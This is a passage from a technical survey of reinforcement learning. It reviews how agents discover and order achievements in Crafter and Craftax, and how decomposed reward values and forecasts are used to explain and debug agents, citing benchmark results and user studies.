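SEA next works out which achievements depend on which. It records $i$ as a prerequisite of $j$ if $i$ came before $j$ in nearly every episode where $j$ happened, and then removes links that other links already imply. For example, wood comes before a table and a table before a wooden pickaxe, so SEA removes the direct link from wood to the pickaxe. In Crafter, the resulting graph differed from the true one in 11 of 272 possible links.

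This rule unavoidably produces some errors, because a habit of the recorded agent looks the same in the data as a requirement. If the agent always drank before it mined coal, SEA's graph would show drinking as a requirement for mining coal. This does little harm to training, since drinking first still works, but the graph would mislead a person who read it as the rules of the game.

SEA then trains one sub-policy for each known achievement and another to explore for unknown ones. A controller picks a target whose prerequisites the agent has already met, usually one that follows directly from the last achievement. About 40% of the time it picks exploration instead, so the agent often starts exploring from a point that took many steps to reach.

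Each sub-policy receives a reward of 1 only when the classifier recognises its target. SEA therefore attributes reward to events, and the component rewards are the game's own rewards sorted by achievement. Only one sub-policy acts at a time, as in MAXQ, so SEA doesn't add up value heads to choose an action.

Zhou and Garg tested SEA in an easier version of Crafter with 21 achievements, where the agent couldn't lose health. They also made creatures invulnerable to weak weapons, so the agent had to make stronger ones to defeat them, and ended an episode after 100 steps without a new achievement. The four hardest achievements were making an iron pickaxe, making an iron sword, defeating a zombie and collecting a diamond. IMPALA is the actor-critic from the key-to-door experiments, and RND is a bonus for unfamiliar observations.

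| Agent | Steps | 17 easier achievements | Four hardest | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 500 million | 92.5% | 49.3% | 4.2% |
| IMPALA | 1 billion | 93.9% | 0% | 0% |
| IMPALA with RND | 1 billion | 93.2% | 0.15% | 0% |
| DreamerV2 | 2.5 million | 76.2% | 0% | 0% |

SEA's 500 million steps include 200 million for the agent that recorded the first episodes. The comparison with IMPALA is strong evidence for the whole method, but it doesn't separate the effect of splitting the reward from the effect of choosing targets in a sensible order. The diamond result also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points.

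SEA works poorly with little experience. Moon and colleagues, whose own method comes next, ran it for a million steps in the original Crafter, and it scored 1.2%, below the 1.6% scored by Hafner's random agent.

### Predicting the next achievement

In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023) began with PPO, which has no planner and no model of achievements. A larger network and better normalisation raised its score from 8.2% to 15.6%, slightly above the 14.8% of DreamerV3, then the best agent trained from scratch. They then froze the network's internal representation and trained a simple classifier on it to predict which achievement the agent would complete next. The classifier was right 44.9% of the time, though usually with low confidence, so PPO had evidently learned something about the order of achievements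 without being given labels.

Their method, achievement distillation, strengthens this ability. It pauses PPO from time to time and trains the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a vector, on recent episodes. Let $g$ be the next achievement after step $t$, and let $t'$ be another step chosen at random from the same episode. The main loss is

$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\psi(s_t,a_t)\cdot\nu(g)/\lambda}}{e^{\psi(s_t,a_t)\cdot\nu(g)/\lambda} + e^{\psi(s_{t'},a_{t'})\cdot\nu(g)/\lambda}}\right].$$

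Here $\psi$ is a vector for a state and action, $\nu(g)$ is a vector for the achievement, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The achievement's vector comes from the change in the encoder's output between the images before and after the reward. The loss is 0.69 if both steps are equally similar to the achievement, and it falls as step $t$ becomes more similar and $t'$ less so. For instance, the vectors for the steps before the agent collects iron come to resemble the vector for collecting iron.

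These vectors could still depend on details of one map, such as the trees around the iron. A further loss therefore compares pairs of episodes. An optimal transport algorithm, which pairs up two sets so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible, matches the achievements in one episode with similar ones in the other and leaves uncertain ones unmatched. Training then pulls the matched vectors together, whereas SEA relies on its network and clustering for this. The agent also receives the vector of its last achievement as input, which serves as a short-term memory.

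| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Improved PPO | 15.6% |
| With prediction of the next achievement | 19.0% |
| With matching between episodes as well | 20.4% |
| With memory as well | 21.8% |

The full agent collected iron in over 3% of training episodes, about 20 times as often as DreamerV3. It made iron tools in about 0.01% of episodes and found a diamond only in some runs. The same simple classifier could now predict the next achievement 73.6% of the time. The method also raised PPO's score from 29.6 to 71.0 in Heist, a game about opening coloured locks in order.

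Achievement distillation uses events only to shape the agent's representation. It needs rewards to detect when an achievement happened, but it never assigns those rewards to separate sources, and the agent still has a single value estimate. During the extra training, two penalties keep the policy and the value estimate from changing. The method doesn't need a list of achievements or their number, and it learns much faster than SEA. But it doesn't produce a readable dependency graph or a policy that a person could direct towards a chosen achievement.

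### Events as changes in the observation

The Event-Aware World Model (EAWM), from Peng, Li and colleagues' *From Observations to Events* (2026), finds events without using rewards. It builds on agents that learn a world model, a simulator in which the agent can practise without acting in the real environment. Such models usually learn to predict whole observations, including details irrelevant to the task. EAWM also learns to predict what will change.

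An automatic event generator labels the changes. For images, it keeps a statistical model of each pixel's usual brightness and records an event when the new brightness doesn't fit the model. For a number such as a joint angle, it records an event when the change is larger than a set fraction of the number's range. For a category, such as the type of terrain in a cell, any change counts. These events are much smaller than an achievement such as "collected iron", which may involve several of them, and most events have nothing to do with reward.

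A segmentor then checks what share $\alpha$ of the inputs changed. If the share reaches a threshold, usually one half, the segmentor treats the moment as a boundary between two scenes and switches off event prediction for that step. Otherwise the model minimises

$$L_{\text{event}} = \sum_m \beta_m\, g(\alpha_m)\, L_m,$$

where $m$ is a type of input, $L_m$ is the error in predicting its events, $\beta_m$ is a fixed weight and $g$ is the segmentor's output. In the version for Craftax, $g$ is larger when events are rarer. Suppose the agent sees 100 map cells and the threshold is 50. If a monster's move changes 2 of them, $g$ is about 25. If 25 cells change, it is about 2, and if a new floor replaces 80, it is 0.

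Peng and colleagues added this to two existing agents, DreamerV3 and Simulus. The gains of 10 to 45% are relative to the corresponding unmodified agent.

| Benchmark | Base agent | With event prediction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100K, mean score relative to humans | 1.609 | 1.818 | 13% |
| Craftax 1M, share of maximum reward | 6.59% | 7.23% | 10% |
| DeepMind Control, ten hard tasks | 606 | 724 | 19% |

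The 45% figure is for DMC-GB2, which tests robot-control agents with colours and backgrounds they never saw in training. Ignoring irrelevant detail should help most there. Across all 20 DeepMind Control tasks, the gain over DreamerV3 was about 8%.

The Atari result is weaker than it looks. Peng and colleagues tuned the new settings on six of the 26 games, and in their published scores those six account for the entire rise in the mean. On the other 20 games, the mean is slightly lower than Simulus's, mostly because of a large drop in Road Runner. They used the same settings for the other benchmarks, so this problem doesn't affect those gains.

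In Craftax, EAWM raises the score from about 14.9 points to 16.3 out of 226, a gain smaller than the reward for one achievement of the second-easiest kind. EAWM doesn't attribute any reward to these events. Its reward predictor outputs one total, and the agent doesn't run the event predictor while it learns its policy. The results show that predicting change can help an agent learn, but not that the agent identifies which change earned a reward.

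### The best current agents

*Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) probably reports the highest published result on Craftax-Classic with a million steps. World models often make objects vanish or multiply, such as by turning one cow into two. The paper's method, ITC, builds each predicted image partly by copying pieces of the previous one, and uses optimal transport to decide where each piece goes. It extends a world model by Antoine Dedieu and colleagues that held the previous record.

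| Agent | Score | Reward out of 22 | Splits reward by achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 1.2% | 0.6 | Yes |
| DreamerV3 | 14.8% | 10.9 | No |
| Achievement distillation | 21.8% | 12.6 | No |
| Dedieu and colleagues | 27.9% | 14.8 | No |
| ITC | 35.6% | 15.9 | No |
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 | |

The first three agents played the original Crafter, and the next two played Craftax-Classic, which differs slightly. ITC earns more reward than the human experts but has a lower score, partly because the score includes episodes from early in training, while the reward is measured only at the end. Most of its improvement over the older world model came from a better way of encoding position in space and time, and a smaller part came from the copying.

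On the full Craftax with a million steps, ITC reached 7.09% of the maximum reward, about the same as EAWM's 7.23%. *CODE-SHARP* (February 2026), which represents skills as hierarchical reward programs, reported that no trained algorithm was known to have got past the first four of the game's nine levels.

Much longer training nearly solves Craftax-Classic, again without splitting the reward. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained PPO for 100 billion steps and examined a copy saved after 10 billion. That copy completed almost every achievement in a typical episode but collected a diamond in only 35% of episodes. *SCALAR* (2026) reports similar rates of 35–40% for most of its comparison agents and attributes them to the long search that a large map requires.

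Naderi and colleagues also tested what information the agent's single value estimate contained by editing only one detail of a state. In 95.6% of cases, the estimate was higher when a diamond was in view and the agent had an iron pickaxe than when only one or neither of these was true. A fuller inventory usually lowered the estimate. This makes sense for an agent without memory, because its tools show which rewards it has already collected. A single value function can therefore contain a good deal of information about separate achievements, but finding it took carefully designed edits.

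The tests also revealed a problem with the health reward. In 69% of episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava, usually when it was short of food, water or energy. Once it has collected most achievements, it has little left to gain except by regaining health it has lost. Losing a point on the next step and regaining it ten steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01, while dying in lava carries no penalty. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava. It also collected diamonds and ate home-grown plants, its two weakest achievements, significantly more often.

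## Explaining and debugging agents with separate reward values

Naderi and colleagues had to edit game states one detail at a time to find out what their Crafter agent's single value estimate contained. When an agent has a separate value head for each reward source, a person can read some of this information directly. The heads show how much reward the agent expects from each source for every action, usually as a bar chart. The bars explain the agent well only if they describe what it will do, which depends on how its designers trained the heads.

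Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compared three ways of training a separate value head for each reward source. Separate Q-learning heads, as in Pac-Boy, each learn values as if the agent will pursue only one source, so those values can describe behaviour that will never happen. Sarsa heads learn values for the agent's behaviour during training, including random exploratory moves that normally stop afterwards. Making fewer random moves doesn't solve this, because explaining a choice requires comparing the chosen action with others, and the agent must try those others to learn their values.

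The third method, decomposed-reward Q-learning or drQ, updates every head on the agent's joint choice of next action, as one of the Pac-Boy agents did. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, with tables over the full state, each head converges to the reward that the optimal policy will collect from its source. Standard proofs show that the sum of the heads converges. Convergence is harder to prove for the individual heads because the joint choice keeps changing early in learning, which changes what every head should predict. They show that after a finite number of updates the process becomes a contraction, so the remaining errors steadily shrink.

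### Comparing two actions

A reward difference explanation, or RDX, is the gap between two actions, source by source:

$$\Delta_i(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_i(s,a_1) - Q_i(s,a_2)$$

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man can go left or right, and the agent has four heads.

| Source | Left | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| Power pellets | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Blue ghosts | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Dying | −3 | −4 | +1 |
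| Total | 22 | 19 | +3 |

The agent goes left, although it expects fewer pellets there. With ten or more sources, a full list of differences would be hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX. Its positive part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together:

$$\text{MSX}^+ = \text{the smallest set } M \text{ with } \sum_{i \in M} \Delta_i > d, \qquad d = \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i < 0} |\Delta_i|$$

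Here $d$ is 6. An algorithm can find the set by adding advantages, largest first, until their total exceeds $d$. Blue ghosts give 5, and power pellets bring the total to 8, so the lower risk of dying isn't needed.

The negative part of the MSX shows why every advantage in the positive part is necessary. Without the smaller of the two advantages, the agent would be left with an advantage of only 5. The smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than 5 contains only the pellets. The full explanation is therefore that the agent goes left because blue ghosts and power pellets together outweigh the pellets it gives up.

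The result depends on how the designer divided the reward. If blue ghosts and power pellets were a single source called "hunting", its advantage of 8 would be sufficient on its own. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) still includes both the RDX and the MSX as methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents.

### Faults that a single value would hide

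Juozapaitis and colleagues first tried the three kinds of heads in Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. The grid is small enough that they could calculate the exact values of any policy. By the end of training, the drQ and Sarsa heads had errors close to zero, while the separate Q-learning heads had large errors.

The agent with separate Q-learning heads also got stuck directly below the treasure, where it kept trying to move right into a wall instead of going up. Its bars showed that the head for gold predicted extra reward for every action that didn't end the episode, because an agent maximizing only gold could still go and collect some. This is the same kind of attractor found in Pac-Boy. The total value alone wouldn't have shown which head caused the problem.

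In Lunar Lander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The reward includes a bonus for landing, penalties for crashing and using fuel, and four shaping rewards for things like slowing down and getting closer to the pad. The drQ agent landed well, but a developer who cares about safe landings would want to know that its MSXs consisted almost entirely of shaping rewards, even near the ground, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most.

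The bars also showed that some separate Q-learning heads predicted large positive values for sources that could only give penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights, which could push a prediction slightly above zero early in training. Later updates then amplified the error. If the values had been shown only as a total, other sources could easily have hidden the wrong sign.

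### Tests with people

These were case studies by people who had built the agents. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people at Oregon State University. None were computer science majors or had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four quadrants at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each attack, then saw the agent's choice. One group also saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps (images showing which parts of the input most affected each head), a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

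People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply that this difference in treatment accounted for about 12% of the variation in the two groups' scores. Across all participants, seeing reward bars also made a significant difference (p = 0.012), but it accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Neither kind of explanation alone was significantly better than no explanation.

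The agent had a flaw. It predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned its values with Sarsa while choosing at least a tenth of its actions at random, and some of those actions hit friendly units. Only eight participants described this flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars.

Explanations didn't make people reliably better at predicting the next attack. At three decision points, the group that saw both kinds of explanation did worst and the group that saw neither did best. Some people who saw both tried to take everything into account, while those who saw neither guessed correctly from a simple rule, such as "attack the weakest enemy". People who saw reward bars also found the task more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps, a moderate effect of 0.54 standard deviations, according to a longer account of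 the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020).

Reward bars explain one decision at a time, so researchers often combine them with other displays. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six such papers. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combined the bars with HIGHLIGHTS, which summarises an agent's behaviour by showing moments when its choice of action matters most. The paper reports two online studies, one with a driving game (127 participants after screening) and one with Ms. Pac-Man (159 after screening). Participants saw either important moments or random ones, with or without reward bars, and judged which of two reward sources the agent gave more weight to.

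Bars improved these judgements significantly in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall. It may have helped with close calls. One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and participants judged its priorities correctly at these rates:

| | Random moments | Important moments |
|---|---|---|
| Without bars | 18% | 26% |
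| With bars | 44% | 55% |

The test suited the bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because participants could read the answer almost directly from the chart. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers had also chosen the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. In the driving game, people who saw bars were right more often than the others but no more confident or satisfied.

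### Separate critics in continuous control

Developers can also use the heads to find out why training is going badly. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by James MacGlashan and colleagues, adapts the idea to actor-critic agents, in which a policy network chooses actions and is trained using a value network, the critic. Their agent, SAC-D, is a version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions such as engine thrust. SAC adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward, and SAC-D has a separate head for this bonus.

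SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, since learned values tend to be too high. SAC-D finds the critic with the lower total and uses all its heads. Taking the lower estimate for each head separately turned out to be a mistake, because it can give a total below both critics' totals. Suppose one critic's heads output 5 and 1, and the other's output 2 and 5. The totals are 6 and 7, so SAC-D uses 5 and 1. The lower values for each head are 2 and 1, which add up to only 3.

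MacGlashan and colleagues compared the agents in eight environments, with ten runs each. The version that took the minimum for each head did significantly worse than SAC. With CAGrad, a method for training several outputs whose errors push the network's weights in different directions, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC overall, though less consistently, and much better on a hard walking course. Without CAGrad, SAC-D did worse than every other version in Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot. Splitting the value therefore needn't reduce performance, but it makes the critics harder to train.

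A large bar may have little effect on a decision. If a head predicts 100 whatever the agent does, it can't favour one action over another. The paper's influence metric therefore measures how much a head changes the direction in which the critic pushes the policy:

$$I_i(s) = \eta\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \big\rVert$$

Here $a$ is the policy's current action, $Q_{\neg i}$ is the sum of all heads except $i$, and $\eta$ is a step size. Since the heads add up, the difference is the slope of head $i$ with respect to the action, multiplied by any weight on that head. The constant head has zero slope, so it has no influence.

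The metric takes little compute but considers only small changes to the action. It can miss the influence of a head that rules out a very different action, such as driving off a cliff, because that head's value may be flat around the current action. If an agent has only two heads and its action is exactly at a smooth peak of their total value, their slopes must cancel, so the metric always gives each head half the influence.

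MacGlashan and colleagues used these tools to find several design faults. In Lunar Lander, the landing-bonus head's prediction correctly rose during the descent but stayed flat after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before giving the bonus, and the agent's input doesn't change during that time. The input wasn't Markov, because it was the same just after landing as just before the bonus. The predictions improved greatly after they added an input measuring how long the spacecraft had been motionless.

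Another fault appeared on the hard walking course, where a two-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the penalty had far more influence than the reward for progress. The robot had learned to stand still, so the head for progress predicted almost no reward. MacGlashan and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 0.01 at first and raised the multiplier to 1 during training. The robot then made significantly more progress early on and learned faster.

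Like the penalty heads in the earlier study, the crash head in Lunar Lander sometimes predicted values with the wrong sign. Forcing its predictions to stay negative made them easier to interpret but didn't improve the landings. SAC-D eventually learned good policies in both environments without these repairs, so the examples show more clearly how to find faults than how much the repairs help.

### Forecasts that need no named sources

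All these methods require someone to name the reward sources. A split by time doesn't. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* replaces an agent's single Q-value with a list of the rewards it expects on each of the next $N$ steps, plus one number for everything later. In the paper's example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the two Q-values are similar, but the discounted forecasts are very different:

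| Direction | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | 4 steps later | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The network learns each entry in a state's forecast from the entry one place earlier in the next state's forecast. Training only the sum of the forecast's entries didn't recover the right entries, just as the total reward doesn't determine its sources.

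Developers can add the forecast to an existing agent. The researchers trained new networks to replace published DQN agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Each new network learned first from the old agent's recorded play, then from four million steps of its own, with an extra loss that pushed its choices toward the old agent's. The new agents approached or matched the old ones' scores. In one set of runs, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the old ones. Training took about seven hours on a single graphics processor.

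In Space Invaders, the forecast showed a likely reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the player can shoot. In Seaquest, it showed that waiting before firing would only delay the reward. In Breakout, a saliency map highlighted the ball for the next step's reward and the remaining bricks for the reward 40 steps ahead.

Such forecasts may be harder to use than they look. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to die quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from one game state and an explanation.

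| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards, with a description | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

Participants identified the agent whose goal was to die from 50.5% of its forecasts, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. The average for the other three goals was about 30%. Participants were often overconfident, and how well they thought they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy. The study didn't include separate bars for each reward source. Those might have worked better, since the name of the largest source would often have revealed the goal.

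*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* presents a method that forecasts events as well as rewards. If an outcome is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its expected value $h$ steps ahead is the probability of the event at that time. For example, a display could show a 70% chance of picking up a passenger on step 7. The method learns these forecasts for an already trained policy, and it can compare the agent's chosen action with those it rejected.

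The forecast ignores everything after a fixed horizon $H$. If outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the omitted part of the value is at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. With $H = 40$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 0.15 out of a possible 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 67 out of a possible 100, so a 40-step forecast could miss most of the value.

### Which features produced the bar

A bar for "blue ghosts" doesn't show whether the agent's prediction was based on the ghosts. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from Gopher in which a saliency map for the value head that predicts the reward for filling holes highlighted the scoreboard. The score goes up as a result of filling a hole, so it can't be the cause of the reward. Either the head had learned to rely on the score or the map was misleading, and the map alone doesn't show which.

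The paper's method looks for the parts of the state that cause each component reward. One version, R-Mask, learns a small, distinct mask over the network's features for each source, much as RD2 does. The other, Q-Mask, makes each value head choose actions using only its masked features.

A test of R-Mask measured how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked features as from the full state. The rate was 85% in Gopher but only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man, where the masks left out information that affected about a third of the agent's decisions. When the masks were not required to be small and distinct, the rate in Ms. Pac-Man rose to 88%.

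Q-Mask avoids this gap because its heads receive nothing else, but the restriction can hurt performance. In Ms. Pac-Man, its agent scored 19.8, compared with 27.9 for R-Mask. Its masks in Gopher also included irrelevant objects. Q-Mask identified the true causes better in a simple version of Monster-Treasure, so the problem may come from learning the masks and the policy together from images.

### Whether the displayed values drive the agent

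"Faithful" can mean that the displayed values determine the agent's choice or that they correctly predict what will happen. A method can satisfy either requirement without the other.

| Displayed values | Do they determine the action? | What they estimate |
|---|---|---|
| drQ heads | Yes | Reward under the agent's own policy |
| Sarsa heads | Yes | Reward if the agent keeps exploring |
| Separate Q-learning heads | Yes | Reward if the agent pursues one source |
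| SAC-D heads | Indirectly, by training the policy | Reward under the current policy |
| Forecasts in a retrained agent | Yes, in the new agent | Rewards under the new agent's policy |
| Forecasts learned for a finished policy | No | Outcomes of that policy |

Septon and colleagues used separate Q-learning heads, and their bars showed the values that the agent added up to choose an action. However, the bar for blue ghosts estimated what the agent could earn by hunting only ghosts from the next step on. A person could therefore correctly conclude that the ghost reward had decided the move but misjudge how many ghosts the agent would eat. Similarly, the strategy-game agent did include a penalty for hurting its friends in its calculation, although the accidents that had taught it to expect this penalty stopped when training ended.

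Heads that researchers fit after training can fail to explain an agent's mistakes, because they learn from the rewards that actually occur. Suppose an agent opens a door because it wrongly expects a reward behind it. The head would correctly predict no reward there, and so would give no reason for opening the door. Retraining the agent avoids this problem, but the resulting explanation describes the new agent and may not apply to the old one in states where the two choose differently.

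*TalkToAgent* also explains a trained agent from the outside. It uses five language-model agents: one interprets the user's question and picks an explanation tool, one writes code, two check and debug the code, and one describes the results. To split a Q-value, the system simulates what happens after the chosen action and adds up each component of the rewritten reward function separately. The test case was a SAC agent that controlled the pumps for four connected water tanks.

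A user can also ask what a more cautious controller would have done, one that moves each pump setting only part of the way towards the agent's choice. If the agent jumps from 4 volts to 8 and stays there, a controller that goes halfway each time would use 6, then 7, then 7.5. The system can simulate this controller and compare its rewards with the agent's.

With GPT-4.1, *TalkToAgent* matched 96.7% of questions to the right tool, but this figure doesn't measure whether the explanations were correct. Its simulated rewards are only as accurate as the simulator, and they don't show what the agent's critic expected. It would be easy to check that the reward components in the generated code add up to the original reward on every step, which would catch missing terms but not mislabeled ones.

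Even correct labels can mislead. When Ms. Pac-Man eats a power pellet mainly to turn the ghosts blue, the pellet, like the key in the gated maze, gets no credit for the reward that follows. The bar for power pellets therefore stays small, and a reader could wrongly conclude that they matter little to the agent's plan.
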